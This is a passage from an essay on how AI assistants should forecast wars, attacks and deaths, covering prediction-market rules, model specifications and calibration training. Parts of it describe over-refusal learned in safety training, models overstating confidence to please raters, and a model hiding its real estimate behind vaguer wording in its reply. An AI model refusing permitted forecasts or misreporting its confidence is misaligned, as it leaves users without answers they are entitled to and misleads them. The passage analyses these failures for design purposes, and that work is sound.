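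A soldier who knows an attack is coming could make the same profit without causing it. But buying that many contracts would push up the price, which could warn the target and put other soldiers at risk. In April 2026 the CFTC charged an American service member with using confidential information about a military operation to bet on contracts related to Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The CFTC also worries that foreign spies might approach people with security clearances to get information they can trade on.

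Attackers could also use a market to mislead. If they bet against their own attack, the price would fall and the authorities might look elsewhere.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, once funded a market of this kind, the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. They could also have made conditional bets, for example on how a country's stability would change if American troops left. Its backers hoped that prices would combine pieces of information that intelligence agencies kept separate.

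The project's website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat among its sample bets. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the planned market, and Wyden called betting on terrorism "ridiculous" and "grotesque". The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, has since defended it. He argues that it was mainly about the region's stability and that the sample bets gave a false impression. The planned stakes were also far too small to pay for an attack, and a terrorist who wanted to profit from one could already bet against airline shares. He also argues that anyone who tries to manipulate the price attracts better-informed traders, who profit by correcting it.

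The point about stakes is convincing for the Policy Analysis Market but not for today's markets, where the six accounts mentioned earlier reportedly made about $1.2 million on the strikes on Iran. Small stakes also make a market less useful, because they give people with valuable information little reason to trade. The reply about manipulation works when many people know something about the event, as with an election, but the only well-informed traders on a secret attack may be the attackers.

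### What American law allows

In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it found them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's 2011 rule, *Review of event contracts based upon certain excluded commodities* (17 CFR 40.11, eCFR), is stricter and forbids exchanges to list any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" those subjects. A memo from the law firm Cahill notes that the rule didn't define the five categories or require the statute's public-interest analysis, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

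The rule covers only exchanges registered in the United States. Kalshi, one such exchange, notes on its *Prohibited markets* page that unregulated offshore markets have listed contracts on the forbidden subjects, so American law has moved these bets elsewhere more than it has stopped them.

The killing of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 caused a dispute even on Kalshi, a registered exchange. Kalshi had a market on whether he would leave office, with an exception for death. It settled the contracts at the last price before his death instead of paying $1 per contract to traders who had bet that he would go. Many of them felt cheated, since he was no longer in office.

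Such an exception also changes what the price means. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of leaving office alive and a 15% chance of being killed, so the total chance of losing power is 25%. If death settles the contract at the last price, a fair price *p* satisfies *p* = 0.10 + 0.15*p*, which gives about 12%. An assistant that quoted this price as the chance of the leader losing power would give about half the true figure.

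Senator Adam Schiff introduced the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban prediction-market contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths. In April, eight senators urged the CFTC to use its existing powers to prohibit contracts on war, terrorism, elections and sports. The CFTC had already moved away from automatic bans. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in February the agency withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have declared every contract in the five categories contrary to the public interest.

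In its June proposal, the CFTC instead asked whether the event that settles a contract is itself an act of war, terrorism or assassination. A bet on Chinese military action against Taiwan's territory would count as war, regardless of how many people died. A bet on oil closing above $120 a barrel would not, even if only a war could push the price that high. A bet on whether Maduro is "out of office" would count as assassination unless its terms excluded his assassination.

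The CFTC approved the final version of the rule on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule does not automatically ban contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination, but the agency expects to reject them in the "overwhelming majority" of cases. It has 90 days to review a contract, and if it issues no order by then, the contract can stay on the market. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so the 2011 version still applies.

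Under the new approach, a person who could start a war, or who knew that one was coming, could still make money from oil contracts, just as Hanson's terrorist could from airline shares. But oil prices depend on many things, so the bet is less certain than a bet on the war itself. Oil producers and airlines also need those contracts to protect themselves from price changes.

### Does a free estimate carry the same danger?

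An assistant that puts the chance of an attack at about 5% doesn't pay anyone if the attack happens. Its answer creates no new reason to attack, and a soldier can't sell a secret to it. The main argument against prediction markets on violence therefore doesn't apply to assistants.

The estimate can still help someone who trades elsewhere. If an assistant gives war a 12% chance and a contract that pays $1 if war breaks out sells for 8 cents, a user who trusts the assistant will buy. Many people find that distasteful, but an outsider who profits from a war has not made it more likely. An airline uses the same kind of estimate when it buys protection against war.

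The assistant should refuse if the user seems able to cause the event or to know a secret about it. For example, if a user writes that their unit deploys on Friday and asks which contract would pay best, answering would help them exploit a secret, even if the arithmetic is routine. An assistant that places trades itself would also lose the advantage of being a disinterested forecaster, because the money it trades would depend on the outcome.

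### "The odds are already public"

People usually respond to worries about harm by saying that anyone can look up the odds of a war. This argument is strong for well-followed conflicts, because Metaculus and Polymarket publish such odds, and an assistant that repeats or slightly adjusts them gives a dangerous person nothing new.

The CFTC doubts that market prices on violence are very useful, because the public lacks the secret information that would make them accurate. It also fears that insiders will reveal secrets by trading, which would make the prices more accurate. Both can be true of the same market, because its price may reflect only public news for months and then shift in the last few hours when insiders trade on a secret. An assistant that repeated the price then would spread the leak, although anyone watching the market could already see it.

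The argument that these numbers are already public fails for plans and private people. No market publishes the chance that a particular person's plan will work or that a particular private person will die this year, so the assistant would be producing something new. Public facts can also become more useful when combined. The chatbots in the CCDH test gave many facts that a search would have found, but they selected them for a user who had just described a wish to hurt people.

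### What refusal prevents and what it costs

Suppose a million people ask an assistant how likely an attack in Europe is this year, and ten of them are planning one. If it refuses everyone, 999,990 people lose a useful answer and the ten planners lose almost nothing. Now suppose 1,000 people ask which of several attack plans would work best, and 50 of them intend to carry one out. Refusing withholds advice from those 50, but also from 950 novelists, students and security staff. These numbers are invented, but for a wide range of them the assistant should answer the first question and refuse the second, because a general forecast helps planners so little and feedback on a plan could get people killed.

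Some of the 950 have good reasons to ask. The head of security at a concert hall needs to know where the building is weakest, and so does an attacker. The assistant can explain how to plan exits, train staff and work with the police without ranking ways to attack the hall by their chance of success. To get that ranking, the head of security would have to hire a consultant, who can check who the client is. A small venue might go without it because of the cost.

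A novelist loses less if the assistant won't estimate whether an attack would succeed in real life. A thriller needs a plot that readers believe, and the assistant can still help with the characters, the suspense and the investigation.

A refusal also works only if the assistant recognizes a harmful request, and people can change what they ask for during a conversation. A user might start with the risk of attacks in European capitals, move to one city, then to one building, and finally ask about the chance of getting past its guards. The assistant can answer the first two questions with numbers, but it should refuse by the last one, even if the user calls it another forecast.

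## What do published rules say, and what would a good rule say?

Several AI companies publish model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how their models should behave. Microsoft released its own in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes instructions that apply to forecasts of wars, deaths and attacks, but none of the examples in its section on uncertainty involves such a forecast.

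### OpenAI's instructions in 2025

OpenAI (2025) lists "predictions of future states" as one cause of uncertainty. It tells the model to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. The model should normally use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and should avoid percentages unless the user or the developer (the company that built the app) explicitly asks for them.

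"What's the percentage chance of a war over Taiwan next year?" is clearly an explicit request for a number, but "Will there be a war?" probably isn't. A forecasting hobbyist would therefore get a number, while a worried parent who doesn't think to ask for one would get "I think it's unlikely". The instruction covers only the model's own uncertainty, so the model could presumably still tell the parent a forecasting site's estimate.

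OpenAI also tells the model to use round numbers or ranges for quantities it is unsure of. In its example about how many large animals died out in the last ice age, "100-150 species" is acceptable and "127 species" is not. By the same standard, the model could give the probability of a war as "about 5%" but not as "4.7%".

The section ranks possible answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. This favors attempting a forecast if the model will probably be right. But OpenAI gives only the order, and for forecasts the size of the gaps matters. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the chance of war is 5%. "There will be no war" scores 1.8 points on average and "war is unlikely" scores 0.9, so a model that maximized its score would drop the hedge. The hedge does better only if the penalty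 for a confident wrong answer is more than 20 points. Scoring percentages with the Brier rule avoids this problem, because a forecast of 5% then has a better expected score than 0%.

Other parts of the document count against vague answers. OpenAI tells the model never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. It considers deliberately withholding information a form of lying if that information would materially change the user's understanding. In an example where a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI marks "it's hard to say" as a violation and prefers an answer that gives the likely reasons. A model that estimates a 25% chance of war but writes only "the situation is hard to predict" seems to make the same mistake.

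In OpenAI's closest example to a forecast, however, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the approved reply says that the model can't predict this. OpenAI objects to the alternative, "I'm sure she'll forgive you", because it is false comfort. The example doesn't show what the model should do when it has base rates and news reports to work from.

The instructions on percentages and sensitive topics are both "guidelines", the weakest of OpenAI's five levels of authority, so even the context of a conversation can override them. Nobody can override the rules at the top level. OpenAI also commits to "red-line" principles, under which its models should never facilitate terrorism or other acts of violence, and ChatGPT's users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages other companies that use its models to provide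 the same access but doesn't require it, so a hotel chain could tell its booking assistant not to discuss the risk of attacks.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI updated the spec on 18 August and 29 October 2026. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes the August changes as clearer handling of false premises, new guidance on relationships with teenagers and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It also removed guidance written for older models that didn't reason before answering.

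The October version groups its guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance but kept the default of approaching questions objectively. Models should still be truthful about their uncertainty, which preserves the general idea of the 2025 section on uncertainty.

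OpenAI doesn't mention percentages, predictions, the ranking of answers or the rule on sensitive topics in its August notes, or in the October notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so we can't tell from the notes which of these instructions remain. The advice against percentages seems the most likely to have been dropped, since "use conversational language" is close to a style rule, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. If that includes numbers, someone who once told ChatGPT that they like percentages should get them without asking again.

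In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red-line principles are unchanged, and guidelines are still weak defaults. A complete reversal on forecasts is therefore unlikely, but a single sentence about percentages could easily have disappeared among the many edits.

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of 16 models from six developers, found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A later section covers how outsiders can measure these gaps.

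### Rules or judgment?

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on Claude's character and virtue. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, that is, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats excessive caution as harmful. By the calibration standard, Claude's answer of "7 or 8 March" to The Jerusalem Post was a mistake, because it didn't indicate how unlikely either day was. But calibration alone doesn't determine whether Claude should write "2%" or "very unlikely", since both can be calibrated.

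In 2025, OpenAI defended detailed defaults, arguing that a model could in theory work out the right behavior from general principles, but that doing so for every request is impractical and makes its answers less predictable. A year later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI put more weight on the model's judgment, because more capable models face situations that their instructions don't address.

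Companies have few outside sources to consult on this. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write that little independent guidance exists, propose some of their own, and list eight open problems.

Broad values alone give too little guidance on forecasts of violence. Honesty is a reason to tell a family in Tel Aviv that an attack within a month is 60% likely, but harm minimization could be a reason to say nothing in case they panic. A model that weighs the two each time might answer one family and refuse the next, and the second family could take the refusal as a warning. A written rule should therefore specify which requests get a number and what the model must say with it. It can leave tone, order and length to the model, since someone who has just heard an explosion and a student writing an essay need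 different replies.

### Five policies and one worried parent

Suppose a parent writes in December 2026, "My daughter will be studying in Taipei from February to June. Will there be a war while she's there?" A reasonable range for an invasion or full blockade in 2027 is 1–10%, for the reasons given earlier. If the risk is the same every month, the range for her five-month stay is roughly 0.5–4%.

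| Policy | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Always give a number | "The chance of an invasion or full blockade in those months is about 2%." |
| Give a number on request | "It's very unlikely. I can give you a rough percentage if you'd like one." |
| Use words only | "It's very unlikely." |
| Point to outside forecasts | "One consultancy puts the chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027 at 5–10%." |
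| Refuse | "I can't predict wars. Your government publishes travel advice for Taiwan." |

If an assistant always gives a number, nobody can read anything into whether it gave one, and it leaves a record that people can score. But this rule is too broad, because the assistant would give survival statistics to the cancer patient who wanted recipes, and success rates to someone planning an attack.

Giving a number only on request, which was OpenAI's approach in 2025, keeps percentages out of ordinary conversation and spares people who don't want them. It works well only if the assistant offers to give one, as in the table, because many people who ask "Will there be a war?" have never considered that the answer could be a percentage.

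The argument for words is that they don't suggest more precision than the model has. The tournament data support this to some extent, since rounding forecasts to seven well-defined phrases reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. But the parent hasn't seen the definitions. On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%, and a parent who would accept a risk of 0.5% might not accept one of 9%.

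An assistant that only points to outside forecasts relies on people who publish their estimates and can build up a track record. The developer also avoids spreading its own model's errors to hundreds of millions of users. But the consultancy's 5–10% covers all of 2027, which works out at about 2–4% for the daughter's stay. A parent who applies the full-year figure to the stay will think the risk is more than twice what the estimate implies. For many questions, such as the risk in one small town, no outside forecast exists.

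Refusing is the easiest policy to apply and the hardest to get around by rephrasing. It also prevents false reassurance like that given in the television interview in L'Aquila, and it keeps the assistant from contributing to a panic. But the parent still has to decide whether the daughter should go, and will probably decide from headlines. Refusal is right for feedback on violent plans, where the answer is dangerous, but poor for a question about a war that the parent can't influence.

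None of the five policies suits every request. For public conflicts, the assistant should give a number whenever the user asks how likely an event is, however they phrase the question. For illness, it should first ask whether the user wants an estimate, because nearly three in ten of the cancer patients discussed earlier didn't want one.

### A draft rule

The following rule is a proposal, and no company has adopted it:

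*When a user asks how likely a war, an attack or a death is, in any wording, give a rounded probability or a range unless the table makes an exception. Define the event and the period. In a sentence each, give the base rate, the main reasons for moving away from it, and what news would change the estimate. Change the estimate only for new information or a corrected mistake, never because the user repeats the question.*

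| Request | Default answer | What must accompany it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between states | A range, or a single number for a crisis that many forecasters follow | Period, definition of war, base rate, reasons, what would change it | Don't help anyone trade on a military secret |
| Attack in a city or region | The chance of an attack there and the chance that it kills the user | Period, area, usual rate, official warnings, what would change it | Give shelter advice first if an attack is under way; don't assess a building's weak points |
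| Death of a public figure | The chance of death from natural causes | Period, life-table rate, publicly known illness, what would change it | For assassination, give only the historical rate for the office |
| Serious illness of the user or a relative | Ask whether they want figures; if so, say when the first 10%, half and 90% of similar patients die | Disease and stage, where the figures come from, what a doctor could add | Deal with safety first if the user may be suicidal |
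| Death of a named private person | The rate for people of the same age and sex | Period, and a statement that the figure describes a group | If the user fears violence from someone, explain the warning signs and help them reach a specialist service |
| Success of a violent plan, or lethality of a suicide method | No estimate or ranking, in numbers or words | The reason for declining, and support if anyone is at risk | Published analysis of wars the user couldn't start is fine |

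The parent might then read: "I'd put the chance of a Chinese invasion or full blockade of Taiwan between February and June at roughly 0.5–4%. China hasn't invaded the main island in any year since 1950, which suggests about 0.5% for a period this long. Analysts' current estimates are higher because of China's military buildup. I'd raise mine if governments began telling their citizens to leave. You could ask the university about its evacuation plan."

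That answer takes less than a minute to read. A longer one could make the estimate seem better supported than it is. The assistant can give the rest of its reasoning if the parent asks.

The row on illness fits OpenAI's 2025 guidance on medical questions, which tells the model to inform users without giving definitive advice that should come from a professional. By that standard, an assistant can give survival figures for similar patients but shouldn't say "your mother has eight months." The same document tells the model that when someone is in distress, it should avoid unrealistic reassurance and never change the subject or end the conversation. An assistant that declines to rate the lethality of a suicide method should likewise keep talking with the user.

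The draft should also specify who can override each row. Nobody should be able to override the last one. The others can be defaults, so that a user can ask for words instead of numbers and a homework app for children can leave numbers out altogether. But a developer should not be able to make the assistant give a false estimate, for example by having a hotel's assistant tell guests that the city is perfectly safe. This is stricter than the 2025 spec, which let a developer's explicit instructions override the rule against lying, although OpenAI warned that misleading people might breach its usage policies.

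Assistants should also treat users alike when they ask the same kind of question. If someone who asks whether country A will attack country B gets a number, someone across the border who asks whether B will attack A should get one too. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on fairness, the model should apply the same standards across similar situations, though the rule's example is about grading two students' proofs.

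### The user who demands an exact date

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers". Every consideration supports the same answer, so neither the model nor a reader learns what to do when two principles conflict. The case of the parent whose daughter is going to Taipei is easy in this way, because a rough number is honest, useful and harmless.

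The Jerusalem Post's demand for the exact day of an American attack on Iran is harder, because the assistant can't know it. Under the draft, the assistant would decline to name a day, give the chance of an attack within a stated period, and repeat that figure if the user insisted. OpenAI's ranking supports this, because any single date would almost certainly be wrong, and a wrong answer ranks below no answer.

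The user might then ask, "I know nobody can be sure, but which day is most likely?" This question has an honest answer, and refusing to give it would be over-cautious. The assistant could reply, "28 February is the most likely day, because the talks will be over by then, but I'd give it only about 4%."

The user might also ask for only the date. The assistant should still reply "28 February, about 4%", even though this slightly breaks the user's instruction. A date alone looks like a firm prediction, and a newspaper could print it as one. Putting the percentage next to the date also makes it harder to crop out of a screenshot. Two of OpenAI's 2025 examples suggest instead that the assistant should comply. In one, a user asks for only "Yes" or "No" and gets one word. In the other, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model openly flips an imaginary coin.

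An AI assistant can give a novelist a date for a fictional attack without attaching a probability. OpenAI similarly allows invented government statistics for a satirist, since nobody expects them to be true.

### The user who asks when someone will kill the president

This question assumes that someone will kill the president. The assistant should correct that assumption first, in line with the guidance on unsupported premises that OpenAI clarified in August. It could then add that assassins have killed four American presidents since 1789, a rate of about 1.7% a year, and none since 1963. It could also give the chance that a person of the president's age dies of natural causes within the year, which may be higher.

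The historical rate doesn't help an attacker, because it doesn't depend on the president's guards, travel or schedule. An assistant can give the same answer to an angry user who asks when someone will "finally" kill the president, as long as nothing else in the conversation suggests a plan.

The draft fails, however, for a leader whose country is close to war. Nobody killed a supreme leader of Iran between 1979 and the end of 2025, so Laplace's correction gives 1 in 49, or about 2% a year. That was much too low for Ali Khamenei in late February 2026, when American forces were gathering nearby. An Iranian who asked about the risk had good reason to want a better estimate, since Khamenei's death could change their safety within hours.

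The exception for assassination should therefore be amended to let the assistant adjust the historical rate based on news reports when another state has publicly threatened a leader. The estimate should cover at least six months, and the assistant should not discuss places or methods. Under this rule, it might have told the Iranian that the risk over the next six months was several times the historical rate, mainly because of the chance of war.

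Six months is an arbitrary minimum, and a shorter one would be more useful to people living near the leader's compound. But a one-week forecast begins to show when the leader is most exposed, and a one-day forecast certainly does. The Iranian can learn most of what they need from the chance of an attack on their city, which the draft lets the assistant give for any period. If a user asks which of a leader's public appearances would be the most dangerous, the assistant should refuse, because the answer would rank opportunities for an attack.

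## How can a model be trained to answer this way?

To follow the draft rule, a model has to form a good estimate, report it faithfully, keep to it when the user pushes back, and still refuse to assess a violent plan. Training for one of these can damage another. For example, a model that learns never to refuse a forecast may start assessing attack plans, and one that learns to please worried users may abandon an accurate estimate of 5%.

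Developers train assistants in stages. A base model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, each gets a reward, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those with the highest rewards. The reward can depend on anything a computer can score, including whether a forecast event happened.

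### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose the true chance of a war is *p* and the model says *q*. If the war happens, the forecast loses (1 − *q*)², and if it doesn't, the forecast loses *q*². The expected loss is

*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The model's answer affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q = p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is proper. The second term is the loss that remains even when *q = p*, because the outcome is uncertain. If the true chance is 10%, the average loss is 0.09 for an answer of 10%, 0.10 for 0% and 0.13 for 30%.

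Other reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose the loss were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. For an event with a 10% chance, the average loss would be 0.18 for a forecast of 10% and only 0.10 for a forecast of 0%. A model trained on that score would learn to forecast 0% for any event with a chance below 50%, including almost every war.

Penalizing missed wars more heavily than false alarms would reward a model for overstating the chance of war. If a missed war counted ten times as much, a model that estimated the chance at 5% would get its best expected score by answering 34%. A developer can safely give all questions about war ten times the weight of questions about football, as long as the weight doesn't depend on the outcome.

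### What should a refusal cost?

An honest forecast of 10% loses 0.09 on average. If a refusal loses nothing, refusing is better, as it is for every probability except 0 and 100%. A developer who rewards accurate forecasts but doesn't penalize refusals will therefore teach the model to refuse everything.

Scoring a refusal as a forecast of 50% fixes this. The refusal then gets a penalty of 0.25, and an honest forecast's average penalty is never higher than that. The table shows what a model would learn to do with three different penalties for refusing.

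| True chance of war | Average loss of an honest forecast | Refusal costs 0 | Refusal costs 0.05 | Refusal costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | Refuse | Forecast | Forecast |
| 10% | 0.09 | Refuse | Refuse | Forecast |
| 50% | 0.25 | Refuse | Refuse | Either |

The middle penalty for refusing may be the most harmful, because the model would start refusing once its estimate of the chance of war rose above about 5%, and users would then have reason to read a refusal as a warning of war.

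Researchers who train forecasting models penalize missing answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave each missing answer the maximum loss of 1 during training and a loss of 0.25 in the final test. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of 0.45, and the share of questions their model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Some of the missing answers were probably unfinished responses rather than refusals.

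Ordinary tests of knowledge create the opposite problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a model asked for the day of an attack should name one, since even a 4% chance of being right is better than none. A model asked whether there will be a war should say "no" if the chance is 10%, and mentioning the 10% earns no extra points.

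Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so answering when exactly 90% sure scores zero on average. This works well for facts such as birthdays but less well for wars, because a model that is 95% sure of peace could still answer "no war", and the family in Taipei would not learn of the 5% chance of war. For forecasts, it is better to ask the model for a probability and score that.

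### Learning from answered questions

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss on the confidence. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and the share correct, so zero is perfect. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

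The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 after right-or-wrong training, which had made calibration worse. *CALIBER* (2026) also found that learning calibration on mathematics improved calibration on other tasks, though it remained imperfect. Neither result shows that a model trained on trivia would give good probabilities for wars.

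The point for a correct answer matters because a model could otherwise be perfectly calibrated by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. With the combined reward, a calibrated answer that has a chance *p* of being right earns *p²* on average, so better answers earn more. But unlikely answers earn very little. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used an equivalent reward for questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earned 0.01 on average, and the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding another point for a correct answer raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

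Yes-or-no forecasts are simpler, because the model only has to choose a number. Turtel and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions from Polymarket with news headlines from before a chosen date, and based the reward on the Brier score, where lower is better. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, so that it couldn't memorize outcomes. After training on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated ones, it scored 0.190 on 1,265 new questions when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts for each. The model scored 0.215 before this training, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and the market scored 0.151.

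Some of their early models became wildly overconfident, although the score was proper. The cause was probably a detail of GRPO, a common training algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. The standard version divides the differences between rewards by their spread. Suppose the true chance of war is 10%, and the model answers 2% once and 10% once. If there is no war, 2% scores better by about 0.01. If there is a war, 10% scores better by 0.15, so 10% scores better on average. Dividing by the spread makes these two differences the same size, which favors 2% because it scores better nine times out of ten. The model therefore learns to understate the risk.

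With the standard version, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two outcomes. In their tests, removing it improved the probabilities but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

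Ye and colleagues also scored forecasts made on several dates before each event resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Their model improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, compared with 0.668 when they used one date per event. The gain from using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when a warning is most useful.

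Most of the improvement from training came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from finding better evidence. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. When other models read the articles the trained model had found, their scores improved by only 0.011–0.016.

In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reported similar progress with about 10,000 questions. An open model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, matching the best general models of the time, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The model gained seven points when given prepared research and special forecasting tools, and three without them.

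Results like these can sound better than they are. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions that were uncertain according to the market, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The training did reduce calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

Poor reasoning can also get a good score. One of their example questions, dated 11 June 2026, asked whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, failed to open two pages, and seems not to have accounted for the war between the two countries that year. It answered 20%. No meeting took place, so it received a good Brier score of 0.04. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn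 that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies the outcome.

### What preference training does to probabilities

People who compare answers usually can't see whether the model's confidence is justified, and they tend to like answers that sound sure. Developers use these people's choices to train a reward model, which then scores millions of further answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated bluntly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers put those words before the correct answer instead, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

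An assistant trained with such a reward model would learn to drop its hedges whether or not it was right. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues mathematically that a model's best strategy is to overstate its confidence if raters prefer higher stated confidence and the reward doesn't depend on how well that confidence matches outcomes.

Experiments have mostly found that models are better calibrated after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a base model and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that also had preference training. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Xie, Liu and Yao trained copies of one small model on the same data in three ways. Calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.117 after preference training and 0.135 after reinforcement learning.

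The starting model's error was 0.163, so preference training and reinforcement learning did not increase it in this experiment. But that model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may be why its error was already high. The result is therefore better evidence about how to fix poor calibration than about what causes it, and it suggests that a developer can fix it with a short supervised stage at the end. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked if its answer was correct, so the fix might not improve the probabilities a model writes in its replies.

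Models also tend to reuse a few confidence values. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model tries, so a model that never says 2% can't learn when 2% is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that calibration training worked better after a supervised stage had taught models to use a wider range of values. This could matter a lot for wars, where most useful answers are below 10%.

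The reward must depend on the probability the user reads. If a developer scores a probability in the model's hidden notes and lets preference training shape the reply, the model could write 22% in its notes and "very unlikely" in its reply. The developer could avoid this by scoring the reply itself, perhaps with a second model that estimates what probability a reader would infer from it.

### How safety training can block forecasts

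Safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites evidence that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for a model to reject about 95% of toxic requests. But the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to harmless features of the harmful examples, which the model comes to associate with refusing. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for help bombing an embassy might also refuse "Will anyone bomb our embassy this year?"

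No study seems to have measured how often models refuse to give forecasts, but they refuse many other questions about conflict. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the questions for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), and one model refused 98.2% of them. A public assistant should probably refuse some of those, since it can't tell whether the user is a soldier. When Abboud and colleagues tested models on legal analysis, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused outright in 21.1% of cases and its smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 0.7%. The topic was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

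*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that adding harmless examples with the same triggers as harmful ones reduced over-refusal while keeping the model safe, and that adding general harmless examples left much more over-refusal. For forecasts, a developer could write pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking about the world and the other asking for help with a plan.

| Give a forecast | Decline to estimate |
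|---|---|
| "How likely is a terrorist attack in Paris this year?" | "Which of these Paris stations would be easiest to attack?" |
| "Will the president die in office?" | "At which event next week will the president be least protected?" |
| "How long do people with my cancer usually live?" | "How likely is this overdose to kill me?" |
| "What are the chances of a coup in my country?" | "My unit moves on the palace on Friday. Will it work?" |

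For the requests on the left, the developer would base the reward on the Brier score, with a penalty of 0.25 for refusing. If the outcome is a length of time, as in the cancer example, the developer could score the model's probability that the patient survives a year. For the requests on the right, the developer would reward the model for declining and give no reward for accuracy. In the overdose example, the model would also have to ask about the user's safety and offer help.

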